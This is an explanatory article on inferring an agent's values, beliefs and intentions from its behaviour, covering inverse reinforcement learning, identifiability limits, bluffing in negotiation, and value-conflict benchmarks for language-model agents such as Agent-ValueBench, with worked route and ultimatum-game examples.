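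Observing agents with the same priorities in different environments can separate immediate from future rewards. Cao and colleagues consider two softmax agents that have the same reward function but differ in their discount factors or in the effects of their actions. The formula above must give the same reward for both agents, which yields one equation for each combination of situation and action. Two firefighters in different buildings would provide 8,400 equations with 2,400 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the solution is unique apart from a constant added to every reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easier, exact test of whether two environments differ enough.

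A deadline can have a similar effect. Cao and colleagues show that watching an agent's policy change as the deadline approaches can be enough to infer its reward function, if that function stays the same over time and the observer knows the reward for each final situation. At the last step, only the immediate reward and the known final reward influence the agent's choice. The agent must also be able to reach every situation, and its actions must lead to sufficiently varied sequences of situations.

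However, an observer can identify the reward function completely and still not know the weights. If fuel use is proportional to travel time everywhere, many sets of weights produce the same reward function. Watching the driver in a second city with different streets but the same proportion between fuel and time would not help the observer learn the weights. The observer would need a city where the proportion differs, such as one where many cars are electric and delays add travel time but use little energy.

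### When the ambiguity matters

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines ambiguity by grouping together reward functions that would produce the same data. A method that learns from those data could return any function in the same group as the true one. The ambiguity is harmless for a particular purpose if every function in the group gives the same answer, so a learned reward function can be good enough for one use and unsuitable for another. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) compare data sources and uses of the learned reward on this basis in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

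While the Shanghai network stays the same, the observer's error is harmless, because the recovered weights predict the same routes for the first driver as the true ones. A change to the network can make those predictions wrong. Suppose the city opens an express road that is as comfortable as the driver's usual route, 0.1 better on efficiency and 0.4 worse on sustainability. The new road scores 0.067 higher than the usual route under the true weights, so the driver takes it. Under the recovered weights it scores about 0.015 lower, so the observer predicts that the driver will ignore it. The observer would have had no warning of this mistake, because all the earlier predictions were correct.

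Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's argument that models fitted to people's past decisions can fail when policy changes, because people adapt their decision rules. Any reward function that fits an agent's behaviour is enough to imitate it where it already operates, but predicting what it will do elsewhere may require the right one.

The wrong weights can mislead an observer even if the roads stay the same. The 95% accuracy in the first row of the table was measured on random pairs of trips, many of which the driver would never make. The true weights scored 100% on the same test. An observer using the wrong weights will therefore sometimes mispredict which of two bad detours the driver would mind less. It would also be false to tell someone that this driver cares about sustainability, even if the error never affected a prediction.

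### Checking the values and reporting every compatible weight

Before watching any behaviour, an observer can check whether the agent's options distinguish the values. The relevant correlation is among the options the agent chooses between, which may differ from the correlation among road types or individual streets. Checking the values two at a time isn't enough, because one value's scores may be a combination of two others'. A more direct test is to simulate agents with very different weights and compare what they do. On the Shanghai network, this would have shown that a driver who cares only about fuel and one who cares only about time have nearly the same average costs.

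If two values cannot be separated, the observer can report their combined weight and say that the split is unknown. For the first driver in the table, the observer would have reported a weight of about 0.6 on fuel and time together, which is much closer to the truth than either separate figure.

The observer should report all the weights that fit the agent's behaviour. In the earlier example, the driver took the highway on an ordinary day and drove through the city during the roadworks. If the driver never errs, the second trip requires a weight on efficiency of at least 0.50, so every weight from 0.50 to 0.73 explains both trips. The observer can't tell where in that range the driver's weight lies, but it can conclude that efficiency counts at least as much as sustainability, because this is true of the whole range. For an agent that makes mistakes, the observer can show the range of plausible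 weights by reporting the spread of the posterior distribution as well as its mean.

When several reward functions explain the same behaviour, Ng and Russell suggest picking the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This is convenient when a program needs one reward function to act on, but it adds an assumption rather than evidence. Amin and Singh prefer to rule out candidates with new observations.

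### Finding or creating a choice that separates the candidates

The most informative choice is one on which the remaining candidates disagree. Suppose an option is better than its alternative by 0.65 on efficiency and worse by 0.35 on sustainability. For a driver with weight w on efficiency, its advantage is

0.65w − 0.35(1 − w) = w − 0.35.

A driver who never errs takes the option if w is above 0.35 and refuses it if w is below 0.35. In general, if an option is better by 1 − c on efficiency and worse by c on sustainability, such a driver's choice reveals whether w is above or below c.

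For the driver whose weight lies between 0.50 and 0.73, offering the option with c = 0.35 would not narrow the range, because a driver with any weight in that range would take it. The observer should set c near the middle of the range, at about 0.615, by offering an option that is 0.385 better on efficiency and 0.615 worse on sustainability. Either response halves the range, and five well-placed choices would narrow it to less than 0.01.

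A single choice is weaker evidence of a driver's priorities if the driver sometimes makes mistakes. At a temperature of 0.2, a driver with a weight of 0.2 would take the option with c = 0.35 about 32% of the time, and a driver with a weight of 0.5 would take it about 68% of the time. Raising the stakes without changing their ratio makes the choice more informative. If the option is better by 6.5 and worse by 3.5, the probabilities become less than 0.1% and more than 99.9%, as long as the driver's choices don't also become noisier when more is at stake.

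Amin and Singh use the same idea to recover a complete reward function. Their observer can decide where each action leads. The observer first finds the situations with the highest and lowest rewards by offering the agent direct choices between pairs. For every other situation, it offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst situations, and adjusts the odds to find where the agent switches. A single experiment can test many situations, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations divided by the permitted error.

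Few observers have that much control, so Amin and Singh also consider an observer who must choose from a fixed list of environments. Their greedy rule picks the environment that guarantees the largest reduction in the set of compatible reward functions, whatever the agent does. They prove that this rule narrows the set almost as much as the best possible plan, using only a logarithmic factor more experiments.

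One example is an agent in a maze whose walls the observer can move. If the agent always takes the shortest path to square x, it may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from passing through square y on the way. A different layout reveals whether y matters at all. In another layout, x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, and the agent goes to y, which shows how the two rewards compare.

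Amin and Singh simulated an agent on a 10-by-10 grid in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They first tried to estimate these rewards from the agent's full policy in a single maze, repeating this for 100 random mazes and several settings of a standard selection rule. Even the best combination of maze and setting had an average largest error of more than 5.

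Someone observing traffic can't usually move walls, but a fuel shortage or a new toll may separate the candidates just as roadworks can.

### Questions in the ultimatum game

An observer that can interact with the agent can ask for more evidence instead of waiting for it. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, tested two ways of doing this. They used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer demands part of a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. In their version the sum is 1,000, and 16 proposers and 16 responders play 20 rounds, changing partners each round.

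The simulated proposers have two values, wealth and fairness, and also pay attention to a social norm. Let δ be how much more important wealth is to a proposer than fairness, and P the sum to be divided. The demand d that best suits the proposer's values maximises

U(d) = −(1 + 0.5δ) / (d/P + 0.5) − (1 − 0.5δ) / (1.5 − |0.5P − d|/0.5P).

The paper prints the last denominator as |0.5P − d|/0.5P + 0.5, which is presumably a misprint because it would reward unequal splits. With the correction, the demand is about 525 when δ is 0 and 743 when δ is 1. The demand reaches the full 1,000 at δ = 1.79, the top of the range that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues searched.

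The norm is what the proposer thinks responders expect, calculated as the midpoint between the lowest demand it has seen rejected and the highest it has seen accepted. The proposer's demand is a weighted average of the value-based demand, with weight ω, and the norm, with weight 1 − ω. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues calibrated the agents on 5,950 demands and replies by real people. The simulated proposers closely matched people in the first round, with an average demand of 558 against 562, but by round 10 their average had risen to 647, against 584 for people.

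The observer knows this decision rule exactly and has to estimate δ and ω. The observer can't determine both from a single demand. If the norm is 600 and the proposer demands 650, it may follow only its values and want 650, give values and norm equal weight and want 700, or give its values a weight of 0.25 and want 800. If the norm falls to 560, the proposer will demand 650, 630 and 620 in these three cases, so the observer needs to see it act under different norms.

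Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues searched a grid of more than 19,000 combinations of δ and ω for those that best reproduced the demands observed in 100 runs of the game. With one to four rounds of data, an average of 69.2 combinations fitted equally well. With more rounds, the share of cases with a single best combination rose at first, then levelled off at around 60%.

Their first remedy is a wider search, in which the observer plays the responder in a side game. The observer asks for the proposer's next demand, then accepts or rejects it to extend the range of demands the proposer has seen accepted or rejected. The second remedy uses counterfactuals. The observer picks the earlier round where reversing the response would change the norm most, and asks what the proposer would demand next if that response had been reversed. The table shows the results after ten rounds of ordinary play.

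| Method | Cases with a single best estimate | Extra questions | Spread of δ estimates | Spread of ω estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 57.4% | none | 0.021 | 0.008 |
| Wider search | 86.7% | 8.2 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| Counterfactuals | 83.5% | 1.8 | 0.013 | 0.003 |

Counterfactual questions achieved nearly as much as the wider search with less than a quarter of the questions, probably because the observer could choose any earlier round instead of having to respond to the proposer's next demand. Across different amounts of initial data, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues report a gain per question of 16.5% for counterfactuals and 4.1% for the wider search. They also report that the wider search resolved 33.2% of ambiguous cases and counterfactuals 27.2%. The ten-round figures work out to about 69% and 61% of ambiguous cases, so the lower percentages are probably shares of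 all cases.

The predicted demands were off by about 0.1 on a scale of 1,000, with or without the extra questions. As on the road network, a nearly perfect fit was no evidence that the priorities were right.

The researchers also let the observer set the norm directly, which produced a single best estimate in 97% of cases. Restricting the norm to a more realistic range of 500 to 1,000 did not improve on the wider search with fewer than six rounds of data, and improved on it only slightly with six or more.

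The share of single best estimates exaggerates the ambiguity that remained after ten rounds. The grid has steps of 0.01, so two neighbouring points that fit equally well count as ambiguous, although the difference between them hardly matters. If the reported spreads measure how far apart the equally good estimates were, most were already close together before the observer asked anything. However, no question in this game could reveal the δ of a proposer that follows only the norm, because its demands don't depend on δ.

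Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues did not test either method on people. They suspect that counterfactual questions may be hard to answer, since a person would have to recall what seemed normal at a particular point in the game and imagine it had been different. In the wider search, a person only has to give their next demand, so they recommend it when the number of questions doesn't matter. The simulated proposers answered every question as they would have played, whereas people who know their answers have no consequences may give more generous answers than they would play.

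## When the other agent's beliefs and reasoning are hidden

The observer in the ultimatum game knew the proposers' decision rule exactly, but observers of real agents rarely do. *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* (2024) calls an agent opaque if its policy is private or too complex to understand easily, as with many neural networks. It gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that doesn't slow down enough in a busy area and so seems to put speed above safety. The vehicle may have those priorities, or it may have failed to detect pedestrians.

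### What can be hidden

An agent's choices depend on more than its values. A driver who doesn't know about a new, faster road stays on the old one and looks as if he cares little for speed. A driver who can't judge the width of a gap always lets the other car through, which looks like courtesy. Someone who switched to the highway during a bridge repair and kept taking it out of habit seems to be saving fuel. A courier in his first week tries every route once, including the slow ones, so an observer might think time doesn't matter to him.

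Short-sighted planning can also look like a value priority. Suppose that pumping up the tyres lowers a driver's efficiency by 1 point today and raises sustainability by 0.3 points on each of the next ten days. A driver who values all ten days equally with today counts a gain of 3 points, and should skip the job only if efficiency has more than 75% of the weight. A driver who values each day at 80% of the day before counts a gain of about 1.07 points, and skips the job if efficiency has more than about 52%. If this second driver gives efficiency 60% of the weight and skips the job, an observer who assumes that the driver values all days equally will wrongly conclude that the weight is at least 75%.

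Some agents prefer that observers misjudge their priorities. For example, a driver who edges into a gap to make others give way appears to value punctuality over safety, but she would brake if the other car kept coming.

### Preferences and departures from rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour can separate what an agent wants from its mistakes in pursuing it. They assume the observer already knows the agent's complete policy and environment, so further observation would add nothing. They divide an explanation of the policy π into a reward function R, which is what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and errors. The pair explains the behaviour if p(R) = π.

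Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof picks a planner that produces π whatever the reward. The table applies this result to the driver who takes the highway on ordinary days and the city route during roadworks.

| What the driver wants | How the driver chooses |
|---|---|
| Efficiency and sustainability, with weights of 2 and 1 | Takes the route with the highest total |
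| The opposite, with weights of -2 and -1 | Takes the route with the lowest total |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule about which route to take when |
| To do whatever that rule prescribes | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

All four explanations fit both trips. A different road network could have separated the weights of the Shanghai drivers, but no network can separate the driver with weights of 2 and 1 from the reversed one, because the two drivers make the same choice everywhere.

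Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which one is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to generate the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The two explanations at the bottom of the table consist of the policy and a few extra lines, so they are close to that minimum. The reversed explanation is the ordinary one with two minus signs added, so it is about as simple as the ordinary one.

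Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the ones at the bottom of the table, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They present this argument as a conjecture, and it is the easiest part of their case to dispute. But even if human biases turn out to have a short description, the reversed explanation is enough to show that simplicity cannot single out the reasonable one.

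One weakness is that program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to languages that can express operations such as negation briefly. They also consider penalising slow programs, which doesn't help, and requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That requirement excludes the two explanations at the bottom of the table but not the reversed one, since negating both parts barely changes either one's complexity.

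An observer who only wants to predict the driver can ignore all this. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that no data can change the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions, and either will do for predicting. The difference matters to an observer who wants to help the driver, because a faster, cleaner route would please the ordinary driver and annoy the reversed one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the observer follows, some compatible reward function makes the policy's loss at least half the largest loss possible.

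### Adding assumptions and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't learn these from behaviour alone. They don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

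The methods for estimating weights also make such assumptions. A fixed grounding with positive weights rules out every row of the table except the first. However, restricting the reward function doesn't determine the weights if the planner is unrestricted. A driver who cares only about sustainability should stay on the highway during the roadworks, because it still scores -1.2 against -2.0 for the city. If he wrongly believes that queueing doubles the fuel he burns there, he expects -2.4 and goes through the city. The two trips that seemed to show that efficiency counts at least as much as sustainability therefore also fit a driver who has this false belief and doesn't care about efficiency.

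The observer therefore has to assume something about the planner, and the softmax model isn't enough, because it treats repeated mistakes as preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that models particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infers them together with preferences. They also see promise in a method that starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. The first approach helps only with agents that have the modelled biases, and the second only with agents that aren't too far from rational.

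De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that human values have a rational structure, which lets an observer infer some values from others as well as from behaviour. For example, someone who values punctuality because she values her job probably also values other things that protect the job. This could help with the many values that people never get to demonstrate. His argument doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the rational structure is itself a normative assumption.

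Evidence from inside the agent can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice holds a full house, Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. Her call is consistent with two opposite motives. If she is judging by the cards, she expects to win, and she wants the money. If she is judging by Bob's confidence, she expects to lose, and she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win. The program behind her decision would show whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's confidence, provided that the names in the program mean what they seem to mean.

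An observer without access to the program could ask Alice for her reasons. Liscio and colleagues found this useful in their survey, but Alice may not want to admit her reasons. The observer could also watch her play a hand when she knows Bob's cards. That would separate the two motives, because both versions of Alice act rationally on their beliefs, but it would not expose an Alice who systematically acts against her own wishes.

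### How small errors in the choice model spread

Some assumption about the planner is unavoidable, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong assumption does. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse three standard choice models (perfect optimality, softmax and maximum entropy). For each, they work out exactly how an agent's policy can differ from the model without leading an observer who relies on that model to faulty conclusions about the reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines whether a small error in the model leads to a proportionally small error in the reward, particularly when the observed policy changes slightly or parameter values are wrong.

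The route example shows that either kind of error can be out of proportion to its cause. Suppose that habit adds three percentage points to how often a driver takes the highway, and that the observer uses a softmax model with a temperature of 0.2 that ignores habit. If habit raises the share from 58% to 61%, the inferred weight on efficiency falls from 0.67 to 0.65. If it raises the share from 95% to 98%, the inferred weight falls from 0.19 to 0.02. The second drop is larger because, near certainty, a softmax agent needs much stronger preferences to choose an option slightly more often.

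Assuming the wrong discount factor can cause even larger errors. Suppose an action reduces efficiency today but brings the same small gain in sustainability every day from tomorrow on. Together, these gains are worth γ/(1 − γ) times one day's gain, which is 19 times for a discount factor of 0.95 and 99 times for 0.99. An observer who assumes 0.99 when the driver's factor is 0.95 will estimate the driver's weight on sustainability, relative to efficiency, at about a fifth of its true value.

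*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model with a wrong assumption can match the observed policy perfectly and still give wrong rewards and wrong predictions for changed conditions. For example, an observer who wrongly assumes that a softmax agent cares only about immediate rewards can still reproduce its policy exactly by counting the future rewards the agent expects as part of the immediate reward. However, the paper also cites a result showing that some important predictions about changed conditions hold even when the observer can't fully identify the agent's rewards and beliefs.

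*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a later and more comprehensive analysis, provides formal tools for working out how robust a new choice model is. A researcher who proposes a model of habitual drivers could use these tools to find out which departures from the model would be harmless.

An agent that is still learning may fit none of the standard models. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a no-regret learner, whose average loss from acting suboptimally shrinks towards zero. In general, the observer can find out only which action the learner prefers in each situation. If the learner makes softmax choices, the paper bounds the largest error in the estimated reward, and the bound depends on how often the learner visited each situation. But a learner can fit the softmax model perfectly only if it already estimates the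 value of its actions perfectly, which is unrealistic for people.

### Predicting an agent in a new environment

The observer in Bellot and colleagues' work, unlike the others, knows what the agent is trying to maximise. It also sees the results of the agent's decisions. Only the agent's beliefs are hidden, but this is enough to make its behaviour in a new environment hard to predict.

They assume that the agent has a causal model of the world and chooses the decision with the highest expected score according to that model. They also assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer has watched the agent. They call this second assumption grounding, which is unrelated to the grounding of values. They then bound the preference gap, which is how much better the agent expects one decision to be than another in the new environment. Scores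 run from 0 to 1, so without any data the gap could be anywhere from -1 to 1. If the gap between two decisions must be above zero, the observer can rule out the worse one.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. There are five equally common kinds of patient, and two of them have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for both of these, while treatment 0 works for only one. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure.

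Nothing changes for the 40% of patients who had good blood pressure anyway, and their results give treatment 1 an advantage of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 over the whole population. The AI has never seen the other 60% with good blood pressure, so its model might imply that treatment 1 would work for all of them and treatment 0 for none, or the reverse. The preference gap is therefore between 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, and the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything observed so far. In the first, treatment 1 would work for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%, while in the second, treatment 0 would work for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%.

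In a case like this, the observer can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's known advantage exceeds the share of patients the change affects. If 90% of patients had already had good blood pressure, an advantage of 0.2 would have been enough.

Weaker assumptions widen the bounds. If the AI's predictions for the old environment may be off by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, the range becomes -0.55 to 0.88. The AI may also be pursuing its own notion of health instead of the measured one. If the two agree in at least 90% of the cases that count as healthy by the measured standard, the guaranteed range is -0.64 to 0.82. If the AI knows that blood pressure will change but not how, the observer can't rule anything out. Data from several environments tighten the bounds.

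Bellot and colleagues also ask whether an observer can tell if the agent believes its own decisions are fair. They count a decision as fair to a person if the agent expects that it would have worked out equally well had the person belonged to a different group. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with both perfect fairness in this sense and a large departure from it, so an observer needs evidence other than behaviour to learn how much weight an agent gives this kind of fairness.

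### Guaranteeing an outcome to see whether the agent wanted it

An observer who can change the environment can test which outcomes an agent intends. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024), an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

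This definition refers to the agent's beliefs and preferences, which an outside observer can't see. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which the observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always responds optimally to such guarantees and abandons its original policy whenever an alternative becomes just as good.

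They apply the test to agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must avoid obstacles to reach a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent whose goal is the coin behaves just like one whose goal is the end of the level. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of an agent trained on the standard game, it still went to the end, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many different places stopped heading for the end when a coin was placed in front of it, so by the behavioural definition it had intended to get the coin.

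An agent may also have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, but who would keep her money if donating brought only one of these benefits. Their full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make another action just as good. Testing every possible set is rarely practical, and Ward and colleagues didn't do so for CoinRun.

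The same kind of test could show why a driver keeps to the speed limit on an empty road with a speed camera. If she speeds up once the camera is off, she was avoiding a fine. If she doesn't, fear of a fine wasn't her only reason, or she doesn't know that the camera is off. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their test requires the observer's causal model to match the agent's. The test also shows only which outcomes mattered, not how much. To estimate weights, the observer would have to lower the fine in steps and see when she speeds up.

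### Inferring beliefs and values together

When an observer can't tell what an agent knows, it can treat the agent's knowledge as one more thing to infer. Milch and Koller make this possible by assuming that all agents start with the same probabilities and differ only in what they have observed. If the observer isn't sure whether the agent has seen something, it adds a variable for whether the agent has seen it.

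Suppose a new road is 0.6 better than a driver's usual road on efficiency and 0.4 worse on sustainability. The driver's weight on efficiency is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, and his temperature is 0.2. If he knows about the new road, he takes it on 27% of trips if his weight is 0.2 and 88% if it is 0.8. If he doesn't know about it, he never takes it. The table shows the probability that his weight is 0.8 after he stays on the usual road.

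| What the observer assumes | After one trip | After five trips |
|---|---|---|
| The driver knows about the new road | 0.14 | 0.0001 |
| The driver is as likely to know as not | 0.39 | 0.45 |

After five trips, an observer who assumes the driver knows about the new road is almost certain that the driver cares little for speed. An observer who allows that the driver might not know about it is 91% sure that he doesn't, and so learns very little about his weights. Further trips would only strengthen that belief. If this observer then puts up a sign for the new road, and the driver sees it and takes the road, that one trip raises the probability of the higher weight from 0.45 to 0.73 and is more informative than the previous five.

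An observer who knows an agent's values can also use its behaviour to infer its beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a server in a game who earns 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. The observer can estimate the server's beliefs from the server's choices if the reward is known and there are some restrictions on what those beliefs might be. For most agents, the observer has to make assumptions about both values and beliefs.

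### Agents that gain by being misread

Milch and Koller limit their method to situations where only one agent acts, because reasoning about several agents that are uncertain about each other is much harder. The method therefore doesn't cover agents that change their behaviour because someone is watching.

Suppose two delivery firms have to divide the morning slots at a shared depot, which help with efficiency, and the use of an electric van, which helps with sustainability. Each firm divides 100 points between the two items according to its priorities. One firm, the observer, gives the slots 70 points and the van 30, while the other gives them 20 and 80. The observer proposes that each item go to the firm that values it more, and that the firm with more points then hand over enough of its item to make the totals equal. With accurate information, the observer gets the slots and 9% of the van,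 the other firm gets 91% of the van, and each ends up with 72.7 points.

In earlier dealings, however, the other firm has fought for every slot and given up the van without complaint. The observer infers that it gives the slots 65 points and the van 35. The firm still gets the van, but it now seems to be behind, so the observer compensates it with 26% of the slots. By its real priorities, the firm now has 85.2 points, while the observer has 51.9. The firm has gained by hiding how much it wanted the van, which it would have received anyway. If it had seemed to value the slots at more than 70 points, though, it would have lost the van.

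The observer can make the pretence risky to keep up by offering the van with no slots. This offer is worth 35 points to a firm with the pretended priorities and 80 to one with the real ones. A pretending firm would gain only about 5 more points by holding out for the better deal, so it should accept if refusing has more than a 6% chance of ending the talks with nothing. A refusal is much weaker evidence of a firm's priorities when the firm loses nothing by refusing.

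The observer should also include bluffing in its choice model. Suppose it thinks the firm is equally likely to put the slots or the van first. It expects a firm that puts the slots first to refuse the offer 90% of the time, and one that puts the van first to refuse 10% of the time. If it assumes the firm is honest, a refusal lowers the probability that the firm puts the van first from 50% to 10%. If it thinks half of the firms that put the van first are bluffers who also refuse 90% of the time, the probability falls only to 36%.

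### Making the inference more robust

An observer can learn most by changing the situation so that the possible explanations predict different behaviour. Adding a road sign tests whether the agent chose its route out of ignorance, and temporarily closing the route tests whether it chose out of habit. If the agent may be bluffing, the observer can make the bluff harder to keep up. The observer must also avoid creating the preference it then claims to find. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and infer from the resulting purchases that people really like the products.

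When the observer can't vary the situation, it can model several kinds of decision-maker at once. Suppose the driver who makes ten highway trips in a row is equally likely to choose afresh every morning or to choose once and then repeat the choice out of habit. The ten trips are ten pieces of evidence if he chooses afresh each time, but only one if he is repeating himself.

| Model of the driver | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
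|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses afresh each time | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Repeats the first choice | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Either, with equal prior probability | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

The combined estimate is closer to the habit model's, because a driver who repeats himself is more likely to make ten identical trips. The observer therefore doesn't have to decide in advance how much habit to assume.

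The observer also has to allow for kinds of decision-maker that it hasn't thought of. One rough way is to reserve some probability for the trips carrying no information about the weights. Reserving 20% changes the bottom row to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.18. The observer can't determine from any data whether 20% is the right amount, but if it reserves nothing, it will become certain of its answer after enough trips, even when all its models are wrong.

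Predictions need a similar allowance. Bellot and colleagues suggest that, if an agent only roughly maximises its expected score, an observer should rule out a decision only when another is better by more than a fixed margin. In the original route example, an agent with weights of 2 and 1 prefers the highway by 0.2 points. With a margin of 0.5, the observer would rule out neither route on an ordinary day, but would rule out the highway during the roadworks, when the city route is better by 0.8.

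## Reading the priorities of agents built on language models

An observer can often rerun the same situation with an agent built on a language model, but can't replay a morning to find out whether a driver took the highway out of habit. Such an agent consists of the model, which generates text, and a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, carries out the actions it chooses and returns the results. Anyone with access to the agent can run one situation a hundred times, change a detail and run it again, or ask the agent which of two values matters more.

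An agent's answers about its values may not match what it does. Its behaviour can also shift with the wording of its instructions, its assigned role, its harness and messages from other agents. An observer therefore has to decide whether it is studying the model alone or the whole system.

### Turning value conflicts into a ranking

Researchers usually test these agents with value conflicts, which are tasks where the agent can't fully serve both of two values. Suppose an agent plans deliveries for a courier firm. A parcel is late, and the only free van is due for a brake check. Sending the van now serves efficiency, and checking the brakes first serves safety. The researcher records which value the agent favours, repeats this with many tasks and pairs of values, and fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the outcomes. The formula gives each value i a strength θᵢ, and the agent favours value i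 over value j with probability θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ).

| Pair | Tasks | Outcome | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety against efficiency | 10 | 8 to 2 | 4 to 1 |
| Efficiency against fairness | 10 | 6 to 4 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Safety against fairness | 7 | 6 to 1 | 6 to 1 |

If we set the strength of fairness at 1, the second row gives efficiency a strength of 1.5, and the first row gives safety four times that, or 6. The third row is consistent with these values, so the ranking is safety, efficiency, fairness. Real outcomes are rarely this consistent, so software searches for the strengths that make the full set of outcomes most probable.

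The order of efficiency and fairness is very uncertain, because fair coin tosses would give efficiency at least six wins out of ten 38% of the time. The formula also returns a ranking for an agent whose choices form a circle, such as one that picks safety over efficiency, efficiency over fairness and fairness over safety. An agent that chose at random would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three values, so comparing an agent's share of circles with that figure helps show whether it has a ranking at all.

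These strengths are not weights, because the outcome of a value-conflict test depends partly on what is at stake, which the task writers decide. Such a test would record the highway trip in the original route example as a win for sustainability, although that driver cares more about efficiency. If every safety task involves failing brakes and every delay lasts five minutes, safety will come first for almost any agent.

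### How Agent-ValueBench judges what an agent does

The largest test of this kind is *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026). It has 4,335 value-conflict tasks set in 394 simulated environments, which are working programs that the agent operates through tools. The tasks cover 332 values from 28 "value systems", which here means lists taken from psychological questionnaires. These include Schwartz's values but also several personality inventories, so perfectionism, health anxiety and rudeness count as values. A good part of the results is therefore irrelevant to what an agent cares about.

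The task descriptions never mention the conflict, which appears only once the agent starts work. Each task comes with two reference trajectories, one favouring each value, and a list of observable actions that tell them apart. From these, a language model wrote a scoring sheet, which psychologists then corrected. A language model acting as judge reads the agent's whole trajectory and gives each item on the sheet a score y of 0, 1 or 2. If w is the item's weight, the agent's score for a value on that task is

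A = 10 × Σ wy / (2 Σ w).

Suppose the safety items for the courier task are looking up the van's maintenance record (weight 1) and keeping the van off the road until the check (weight 2). An agent that gets 2 on the first and 1 on the second scores 10 × (2 + 2) / 6, or 6.7, on safety. If it scores 5.0 on efficiency, the task counts as a win for safety.

To check the judge, three psychologists scored 100 trajectories with the same sheets, without seeing the judge's scores. Their scores and the judge's had a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The psychologists found a clear winner in 85 cases, and the judge picked the same value in 80 of them. Its most common error was giving full credit for something the agent had only partly done. The judge favoured the same value 96% of the time when it scored a trajectory again, and the same value won 91% of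 the time when the agent repeated the task.

Those figures show that the judge applies the sheets much as people do, but not whether the sheets capture the intended values. The best evidence on that question is a test in which six psychologists read the reference trajectories without labels and, by majority vote, matched 228 of 240 to the right value. However, these trajectories were written to be distinguishable. Of 1,200 trajectories that real agents produced, 269 were mixed or close to a tie.

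Dong and colleagues tested 14 models and found that their profiles were similar. On a list of five moral values, care or loyalty came first for 11 models, and authority or purity came last for 10. Exceptions included GPT-5.4 Mini, which ranked care last.

The finer details of the rankings are less reliable. On average, each value appears in only about 26 tasks. One of the lists ranks 66 values, which form 2,145 possible pairs, about half the number of tasks in the benchmark. Many positions on that list must therefore depend on chains of comparisons through other values. For example, the list might rank safety above fairness even if the two never conflict in a task.

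### Answers and actions

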